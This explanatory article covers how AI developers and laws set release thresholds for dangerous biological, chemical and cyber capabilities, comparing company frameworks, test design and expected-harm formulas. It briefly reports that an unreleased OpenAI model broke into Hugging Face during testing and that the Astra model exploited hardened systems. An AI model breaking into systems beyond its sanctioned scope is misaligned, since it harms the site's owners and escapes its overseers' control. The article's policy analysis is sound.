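# Release thresholds for AI models fixed in advance from dual-use capability tests

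## What is a release threshold, and why fix it before testing?

A release threshold is a rule that a developer sets before testing an AI model to decide, from the test results, whether to release it. Developers write such rules for a small set of abilities that could help someone kill many people or cause large-scale damage, mainly in biology, chemistry and computer security. Depending on the result, the developer may release the model, must withhold it, or may release it only under stated conditions, for example to vetted customers or behind a filter that blocks certain requests.

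Companies began to write these rules down in 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea that year, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first company policy in September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By the middle of 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own. Such a policy, generally called a safety framework, ties dangerous capabilities to required protections and release decisions.

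At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which the UK government published. According to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the companies commit to setting thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explaining how they chose them. If nothing can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all. The text uses the word "pre-defined" twice but contains no numerical threshold and names no test. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

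Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, stated it most plainly in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or development until they are. In Karnofsky's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and to store the model's parameters where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

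Part of the appeal is political, because someone who expects such a model next year and someone who never expects one can agree to the same conditional commitment. The sceptic expects to have to do little more than the testing. But testers can't read "a substantial chance" directly from test scores, and much of the difficulty with release thresholds is in turning a sentence like Karnofsky's into a number.

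### Dual use, uplift and the baseline

A dual-use capability is one that has legitimate uses but can also help someone cause serious harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop new medicines and might also help terrorists develop new toxins. Removing such a capability would also remove its benefits, so somebody has to decide how much help with causing harm is too much.

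A model's help is usually measured as uplift, the gain in what a person can achieve with the model compared with a stated baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, uses public tools as the baseline, and its control group had an ordinary search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) According to METR, OpenAI's framework instead compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's compares expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI.

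The measured uplift depends on which tools the control group can use. Suppose that 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise with a search engine and 35 of 100 complete it with the new model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the control group could also use last year's chatbots and 30 of them succeeded, the uplift would fall to 5 points, though the model is the same. If each new model beats its predecessors by only a small margin, those margins can add up over many models to a large change that no single test reveals. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, warn of this "ratcheting" effect when developers judge a model by comparison with other models.

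Definitions of "uplift" also vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the definitions in use and finds that they conflict. The research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves the term for harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. A threshold of "significant uplift" is therefore of little use until whoever sets it specifies whose performance is measured, on which tasks, and against what baseline.

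### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of limit that people often confuse. A compute threshold limits the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. A capability threshold limits what a model can do or help people do, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon. A risk threshold sets the acceptable probability and severity of harm. In US civil aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

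Compute is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. People actually care about risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise defining an acceptable risk, using it to help decide where to set the capability threshold, and then relying mainly on the capability threshold for release decisions. American law already contains part of a risk threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which define a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or damage above $1 billion. This definition sets a severity, but a risk threshold would also need a probability.

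How dangerous a model is depends on its capability, but also on how many people want to misuse it, how well defended their targets are, and who can get access to it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, therefore describes a capability threshold as "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models can warrant different treatment. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by a factor for its release condition, the form in which people can use it. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and lower for access limited to vetted users. Open weights, which anyone can download and alter and nobody can recall, may have a factor above 1 because users can remove the protections. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these factors are illustrative guesses, but because expected harm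 varies with the release condition, a release threshold needs more than two outcomes.

Many older industries use the same structure, with an upper and a lower limit on risk. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two limits, an operator may proceed only after reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Releasing an AI model under conditions corresponds to this middle band.

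### Rule-out tests, rule-in tests and the helpful-only model

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes a test that would settle whether a model helps novices produce and release a weapon. Determined people with no relevant expertise would be given some basic equipment and the model and told to do exactly that, and their success would be compared with that of a control group without the model. Nobody may run this test, so all real tests are substitutes. Some have volunteers perform harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, but most simply put questions to the model.

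A low score on a rule-out test is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. This works only if the test is easier than the real task. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60%. Choosing among written answers is much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly cannot do the harder task. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model can, because many models might pass an easy test and still be useless in a laboratory. In the example, such a score leads to further testing. A rule-in test is harder, and a high score on it is evidence that the capability is present.

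Many models will pass the easy test without clearly passing the hard one. A written rule has to specify what happens to them. One option is a buffer, which requires the protections once a model comes near the dangerous level, before anyone has shown that it has reached that level.

Rule-out tests can miss a dangerous capability because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a question scores no better than one that cannot answer it. A user who later finds a way around the refusals gets the capability that the test missed. Testers therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals, but its scores can also understate what the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the protected version of OpenAI's o1 model outscored the unprotected one on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the extra training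 had damaged the unprotected version's performance. They recommend testing both versions.

### Why the rule comes first

A developer that sets a release threshold after testing can choose one that allows the release. Suppose a model scores 58% and the developer then discusses where the threshold should be. Someone proposes 60%, and there are respectable arguments for it. Had the model scored 63%, there would have been respectable arguments for 65%. This can happen without anyone lying, because the people deciding have a launch date and the evidence is loose enough to support several answers. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), who design cyber security tests, want experts to raise their disagreements about the threshold while designing the test, when a dispute does far less damage than it would at the final assessment.

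Testers need to fix the method in advance as well as the number, because the method can change the score. In another invented example from STREAM, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions but 63.7% when it has better supporting software, more time and the best of five attempts counted. The choice of method would then decide whether the model crosses a 60% threshold. The treatment of refusals can also change the result. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20, it scores 50% when refusals count as failures and 62.5% when they are left out. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) identifies the handling of refusals as easy to "optimize" afterwards. It also asks researchers to disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried, since rerunning an AI experiment costs so little.

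Medicine met this problem earlier. A drug trial measures many things, and a researcher who can choose the main outcome at the end can usually find one that improved. Drug researchers have therefore had a legal duty since 2004 to register their trials before enrolling patients, and leading journals have required registration for publication since 2005. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large heart-disease trials with American public funding. Before 2000, when researchers registered none of these trials in advance, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. From 2000 on, when they registered all of them, 2 of 25 did. This comparison cannot prove that registration caused the drop, because approvals of new heart drugs were falling over the same years and the later treatments may have been worse.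 But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which is harder to explain away. Without advance registration, researchers might have reported that measure as the main outcome.

Registration did not stop researchers from changing their main outcomes, since a plan on file restrains people only to the extent that somebody checks their work against it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, compared 389 published trials with their registry entries and found that 130 had changed a main outcome. Those trials reported effects 16% larger on average, although the difference nearly disappeared when Chen and colleagues excluded trials with more than two groups.

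### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Drug companies hope their trials will find an effect, whereas AI developers hope their tests will find "no significant uplift", because that result allows release. In the heart trials, registration was associated with more null results, which is what one wants if the worry is exaggerated benefit. But when the worry is a hidden danger, a null result is the one to distrust, and it is easy to produce by recruiting too few volunteers, giving them only an afternoon, or prompting the model badly. A release threshold therefore has to fix a minimum testing effort as well as a cut-off.

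A pharmaceutical firm pays for its drug trials, but a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) contrasts this with AI companies that publish evaluations of their own models, where "the evaluator and the evaluated are the same entity". Under a voluntary safety framework, the developer is sponsor, tester and judge. Anterola and colleagues add that the tests are often private, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. As examples of what companies have done when they controlled the safety evidence, McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Hiring an outside auditor helps less if the company picks and pays the auditor, an arrangement that has repeatedly caused trouble in other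 industries, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

Developers go on training a model while the tests run, so the version they release may be more capable than the one tested. Medical trial standards are based on the assumption that a treatment, such as a pill, stays the same throughout a trial. The guidelines for randomised trials recommend keeping the model version fixed for the length of a study, which protects the study but doesn't settle what to do about a newer version. A release threshold therefore also needs a rule on when an old result still counts.

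A threshold fixed in advance may still need to change, because the tests are new and often flawed. A developer might discover halfway through testing that the answer key is wrong for half the questions, and it would be foolish to keep a cut-off based on that test. McCaslin and colleagues therefore allow changes after registration, provided that the developer acknowledges them openly. Under this condition, writing the rule first doesn't guarantee that the threshold will stay the same, but it does make any change visible.

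### The parts of a complete specification

Gekker and colleagues work backwards from the decision that the test will inform. A test designer first asks who will use the result and for what, then which people might cause which harm, then which ability would make the critical difference to them, and finally at what level that ability becomes dangerous. The resulting threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat, and easy to resolve, meaning that experts looking at the same results would agree on whether the model had crossed it. For experts to agree, whoever writes the rule must settle at least ten things.

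| Part | What the rule must state | What can go wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might cause which harm, and by what route | The test measures an ability that matters to no attacker |
| Baseline | What the same person could do without the model | A strong comparison makes the uplift look small |
| Tasks | Which questions, exercises or experiments make up the test | The developer drops the tasks on which the model did best |
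| Model version | Which snapshot, and with which protections switched off | Testers examine a weaker model than the public receives |
| Elicitation | How hard testers must work to get the model's best performance, through prompts, tools or further training | Testers stop as soon as the score looks safe |
| Sampling | How many attempts per task, and how many participants | Rare successes never appear |
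| Scoring | Who or what marks the answers, and how refusals count | A refusal passes for an inability |
| Decision rule | Which result crosses the line, and what allowance it makes for chance | The developer picks between average and best score afterwards |
| Consequence | Whether the developer then releases, withholds, or releases under named conditions | The model crosses the line and nothing follows |
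| Amendment | Who may change any of these parts, and where the change goes on record | The line moves and nobody outside can tell |

Real specifications have to be much more exact than the table. Gupta and colleagues count only attacks designed to cause at least 100 casualties, and they define a biology novice as someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but has not completed a degree in the subject. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate a decision rule with an invented developer that moves a model into a higher risk tier if the model meets three of five conditions. These include an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices and scores above the expert average on two or more tests. The developer sends the conditions to the British and American government testing institutes before any test begins, so if it changed them later, others could compare the two versions.

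## What release thresholds do companies and laws set now?

Most published safety frameworks describe dangerous capabilities in words but don't specify which test results would show that a model has them. METR compared twelve of these frameworks in December 2025. Eight contain both parts of a release threshold, which are capability thresholds and conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. These eight belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has only the capability thresholds, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, has only the conditions for halting deployment. Cohere and NVIDIA have neither.

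Seven of the eight also say they intend to draw out a model's full capability when they test it. The exception is xAI, which develops the Grok models.

METR used the versions in force in late 2025. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced theirs, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said the reason was that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds set in the existing document, most of which dates from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also attributes the rewrite to an incident during testing in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still judging its newest model by the April 2025 version.

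### Biological and chemical weapons

Nearly all the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are crossed when a model gives a certain kind of person a certain amount of help in making a certain kind of weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one of the fuller versions. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance must be a meaningful uplift over the tools of 2021.

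The table compares this with the wording at other companies. Anthropic's entries come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, and Meta's come from the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. METR quotes the wording from Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

| Company and level | What the model does | Kind of limit | Baseline | What the company then does |
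|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Uplift | None named | Keeps its current protections against misuse and theft, or improves them |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Lets a well-funded team do without a world-leading specialist | Capability | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Extends protections at least as strong to more uses |
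| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Uplift | Tools of 2021 | Puts safeguards in place before external release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole technical process without human help | Capability | None named | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift, judged by outcome | A world without generative AI | Applies mitigations, with conditions for halting deployment |
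| Meta, High | Substantially contributes to a threat scenario, such as small groups of low or moderate skill succeeding at complex laboratory work | Outcome | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Releases only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |
| Microsoft, High | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert with a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person with a known one | Uplift | None named | Weighs the level in deciding on safeguards and deployment |

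None of these entries gives a threshold as a number that a test could measure; they use words such as "meaningful", "significant" and "substantial". If a model raises novices' success rate in a laboratory exercise by 15 percentage points, two careful people could read any of these policies correctly and still disagree about whether the increase meets the threshold.

The policies also differ on whom a model must help to reach the threshold, which determines whom testers must recruit. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. G42 refers to someone with only introductory biology experience, and Google DeepMind describes the actors by their resources, not their skill. A model might help one group enough to reach the threshold but not another. Someone with laboratory experience can act on good advice that a complete beginner couldn't use, but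 the beginner gains more from having the basics explained.

A baseline fixed in the past, such as OpenAI's, protects against the ratcheting effect, in which each model looks only slightly more dangerous than the one before. But it is harder to reproduce in a trial, because volunteers in 2026 use search engines that answer with AI and learned some of what they know from chatbots. Anthropic gives its 2023 baseline in a footnote to the threshold for novel weapons. It names no baseline for known weapons, where trials with novices are most feasible.

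Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons mainly concerns well-funded expert teams rather than novices. A model meets it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use the model to design and deploy a weapon with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Without the model, the team would have to recruit a specialist from a pool that Anthropic estimates to be in the hundreds. Researchers could hardly recruit enough of these specialists for a trial comparing them with the model, so the evidence has to come mostly from expert judgement and tests of separate parts of the work.

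Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which combines the probability of an attack with its severity. To apply it, someone has to estimate how many more attacks would occur and how severe they would be, and laboratory exercises don't measure either one.

Meta starts from the outcome for a different reason, that catastrophes change less over time than the capabilities of any particular model. It chooses an outcome to prevent, such as the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill, describes scenarios that could produce it, identifies the capabilities that would enable each scenario, and tests for those. An outcome qualifies only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible at present without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Some of the enabling capabilities are modest. For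 example, a model can have graduate-level knowledge of biology, biochemistry and chemistry without being much use to a weapon-maker. Meta therefore treats signs of such capabilities as triggers for further testing, and considers the whole scenario when deciding whether a model has reached the threshold.

Other frameworks are looser still. METR quotes G42's general definition of the biological threshold as the point when a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats". A good textbook might also meet that definition. Amazon refers to capabilities that could cause severe public safety risks and, in this area, to guiding malicious actors in developing weapons.

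### Cyber attacks

In computer security, testers can let a model attempt something close to the real task on an isolated copy of the target. So OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what the model can do, with no human baseline. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

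A model is Critical if, without human help, it finds and exploits zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers do not yet know about) in many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Meta compares what attackers could do with the model to what they could do without it. Its first scenario is an attack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss and takes significantly less money or time than would be feasible without frontier AI. The target must have security typical of its kind. The second is the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws in popular software that would take teams of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. The third is large-scale fraud, which OpenAI's two cyber thresholds do not mention.

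These definitions can classify the same model differently. For example, a model might cheaply find thousands of flaws, each of which an expert team could find in a week. It could well be High under OpenAI's wording, since it automates discovery. It would not meet Meta's second scenario, however many flaws it found, because each is too easy to find. It might still meet Meta's first scenario because of its low cost, if the resulting attacks did enough damage.

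OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold in August 2026 to Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. Experts then set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke the defences of both.

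This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but it does not clearly fit the threshold's wording. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the expert assessments OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to release quickly could have argued that two systems are not many. OpenAI decided the other way based on the evidence as a whole, though no published cutoff score required it to.

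### Where the numbers are, and who decides

OpenAI runs each model through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Its framework does not give these scores. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which also considers the quality of the tests and any other evidence. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or outside testing. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

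At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level after the company tests it without safeguards. Meta chooses the tests for each model based on that model's abilities and the latest research, rather than using a fixed set. Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Microsoft writes in its framework that it prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the science is still developing.

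There is a good case for flexibility, because a rule tied to ExploitBench alone would have needed replacing once Astra scored 100% and the benchmark could no longer distinguish it from any stronger model. But flexibility also lets the people who want to release the model decide what the evidence means after seeing it. OpenAI limits this discretion by counting inconclusive tests against release. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that it wrote to satisfy new laws, it reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

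The frameworks do include numbers elsewhere, mostly for things other than help with a weapon. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes the ability to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Developers can measure these things by timing their own work and counting its cost, but they have no comparable record of biological attacks.

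METR identifies xAI and Magic as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Limits based on benchmark scores are easier for an outsider to check than words like "meaningful", provided that the company publishes the test and the score. But a benchmark measures performance only on its own questions, so even a precise limit gives no protection if those questions don't test the dangerous capability. The commitment to use such limits can also be weak. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, outlines quantitative thresholds that the company "may utilize".

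### What crossing a threshold obliges a company to do

When a model reaches OpenAI's High capability level, the company must secure it against theft and put safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders can use it. If the model reaches that level in cyber capabilities, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI states these conditions in advance, at least in outline.

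For the Critical level, OpenAI instead commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had therefore set the capability threshold but not yet the safeguards required to go past it. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it announced the rewrite eleven days after disclosing that it could not rule out that Astra had done so. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described the stronger protections it had since built and judged them sufficient for release. It had fixed the capability threshold before testing, but it worked out what "sufficient" meant while Astra was already in development, with parts of that work delayed.

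Meta's new framework changes both its risk thresholds and what Meta commits to do when a model reaches them. The earlier version, as METR quotes it, set thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The general test is now whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. This covers more models, because a model cannot uniquely enable a scenario once a rival has released an equally capable model. Meta keeps the old phrase in one part of the Critical level, for risks it cannot mitigate in the planned form of release. Meta has also dropped the statement that it "will stop development" if it cannot mitigate a critical risk. It now commits to continuing development only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Development would still have to stop if the safeguards failed, so the two commitments differ less than their wording suggests.

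Anthropic made a larger change, which the table above understates. In its previous policy, it promised to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever other developers did. Its current policy lists what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do in separate columns. For known chemical and biological weapons, the standard in the industry column is "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

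Anthropic argues that risk depends on all developers together. If a careful developer pauses while others go ahead, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Some of Anthropic's commitments therefore apply only when it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same.

OpenAI has a narrower clause on competitors. It may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Both companies are responding to a real problem, since withholding a capability achieves less when people can get it elsewhere. But a rule that depends on competitors cannot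 be settled completely before testing, because nobody knows yet what the competitors will do.

### What the law adds

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, sets rules for the form of thresholds but lets developers choose their level. Under the measure METR quotes, a signatory must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be defined in terms of capabilities, but may also include estimates of risk or of how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached.

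That last condition means there must always be a tier that no model has reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for cyber attacks, and the third repeats the Critical threshold of the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word. When Astra met the Critical threshold, it had in effect reached the top tier. Read literally, the Code would then require OpenAI to define a fourth.

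A developer under the Code must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI does this by considering the scale and probability of harm that remain after safeguards, with a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further protections. If the risk is acceptable, it records why, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. OpenAI does not state a probability above which a risk becomes unacceptable. The tier tables describe capabilities and give examples, but do not assign particular safeguards to each tier.

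California's SB 53 also leaves the threshold to the company. A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute allows several tiers and prescribes no test or score. Because compliance is now a legal duty, a company that ignores its published threshold may be breaking the law rather than just a promise. The duty also gives companies a reason to avoid precise thresholds, since vague ones are harder to violate.

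Which document the duty covers also matters. OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices meet the new laws, and designates it as its framework under California's law. But the promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic likewise handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents, and uses "catastrophic risk" in its own policy to mean existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

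SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, but their shared definition does not specify which test result should prevent a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes similar figures, for a single incident, among its examples of severe harm. The company's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

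The dollar amounts in the two definitions therefore differ by a factor of hundreds, yet their capability thresholds are nearly identical. This can be defended for biological weapons, since a model that lets novices make a dangerous pathogen could lead to either amount of harm. It is harder to justify for cyber attacks, which vary widely in scale. A model too weak to help cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage might still help cause one billion.

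## How can an amount of harm be turned into a test score?

The law defines a catastrophe in deaths and dollars, but a test produces a result such as "the model completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks". To connect the two, a developer first decides how much added harm is acceptable. It then describes a threat scenario, lists the steps an attacker must complete, and estimates how much the model helps with each step. Next it chooses a test whose score tracks that help, and works out the score at which the estimated harm reaches the limit. Finally, it sets the release threshold below that score to leave room for error.

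Only some of these links rest on data, and fewer do in biology than in computer security.

| Link | Cyber attacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable harm | Judgement, sometimes borrowed from a statute | Judgement, sometimes borrowed from a statute |
| Threat scenario | Incident records, plus judgement about which attacks matter | Judgement, because very few attacks have happened |
| Attacker's steps | Records of past intrusions | Expert accounts |
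| Model's effect on each step | Simulated attacks and expert estimates | Tests of knowledge and planning, with very little on the later physical steps |
| Test that stands in for the danger | Simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish | No standard test of the whole route |
| Cut-off score | Judgement about how far test results carry over to real targets | Judgement |
| Safety margin | Judgement | Judgement |

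### How much harm is acceptable?

Koessler and colleagues reviewed how regulators in other industries set limits on risk. Some look at the risks people already accept, for instance by driving. A few, notably in shipping, weigh costs against benefits. Most copy another industry or country. Copying has produced some agreement on the risk to an individual, and many regulators limit the chance of death to one in a million per year. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year. An AI developer that wanted to copy a limit would have to choose between figures that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

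How strict a limit is also depends on what it covers. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main hazards of a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total risk allowed stayed about the same, even though the new number is more than three times as large. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's business calendar but would leave out harm from a weapon that takes several years to develop. The limit should apply to the absolute increase in harm, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

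### The expected-harm model

Anterola and colleagues express harm as a yearly average, which they calculate separately for each attack path. An attack path is one kind of attack by one kind of attacker, such as ransomware against small firms. For a path labelled *j*, the formula is:

E[H_j] = N_j × P_j × h_j

E[H_j] is the expected harm per year. N_j is the number of attempts per year, P_j is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h_j is the average harm from a success, measured in dollars for cyber attacks and casualties for biological ones. Analysts calculate this once with the AI model and once without it, then add up the differences over all the paths (the sign Σ means "sum"):

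ΔE[H] = Σ_j (E[H_j, with AI] − E[H_j, without AI])

The last step multiplies this added harm by s_r, the factor for release condition *r*:

Added harm under release condition r = s_r × ΔE[H]

In an invented example with a single attack path, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the yearly harm is $20 million. With the model, 3% succeed and the harm rises to $30 million. Public access has a factor of 1, so it adds the full $10 million. A developer with a limit of $5 million therefore can't release the model publicly. If the factor for releasing it only to vetted users is 0.1, that release adds $1 million of harm, which is within the limit.

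Running the same calculation backwards gives a different capability threshold for each type of access. A $5 million limit on harm allows the success rate to rise by half a percentage point, to 2.5%, under public access, and by five points, to 7%, under vetted access. The formula doesn't show which test score corresponds to a 2.5% success rate against real targets, so the developer still has to find that out.

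A capability test also does not measure the number of attempts. If the model attracted 500 more attempts a year, the yearly harm in the example would be $45 million and the added harm $25 million, but the model's test score would be the same.

Another problem with using an average is that it treats a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths as equal to one certain death a year, which some regulators reject. In the Dutch nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, an accident that kills 100 people must be 100 times less likely than one that kills 10, although it is only ten times as deadly. A developer with the same aversion to very large accidents would need a stricter limit for biological weapons than for online fraud, even if the expected harm were equal.

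### What the formula gives for cyber attacks

Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten attack paths, from low-skilled phishing to attacks by states on critical infrastructure, and estimate how many extra attempts the model would cause and how many of those would succeed. For account theft by phishing, they begin with 80 million attempts a year and $10,000 of harm per success. They assume 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed, which adds $19.2 billion in harm a year. They count only the extra attempts, so they leave out any improvement in attacks that would have happened anyway.

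For two paths, both intrusions into large companies, the success rate comes directly from a test. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 runs, so the rate for both paths is 60%. All ten paths together add $67.9 billion of harm a year under public access.

| Release condition | Added harm per year, central estimate | Range across the baseline's interval |
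|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted users | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

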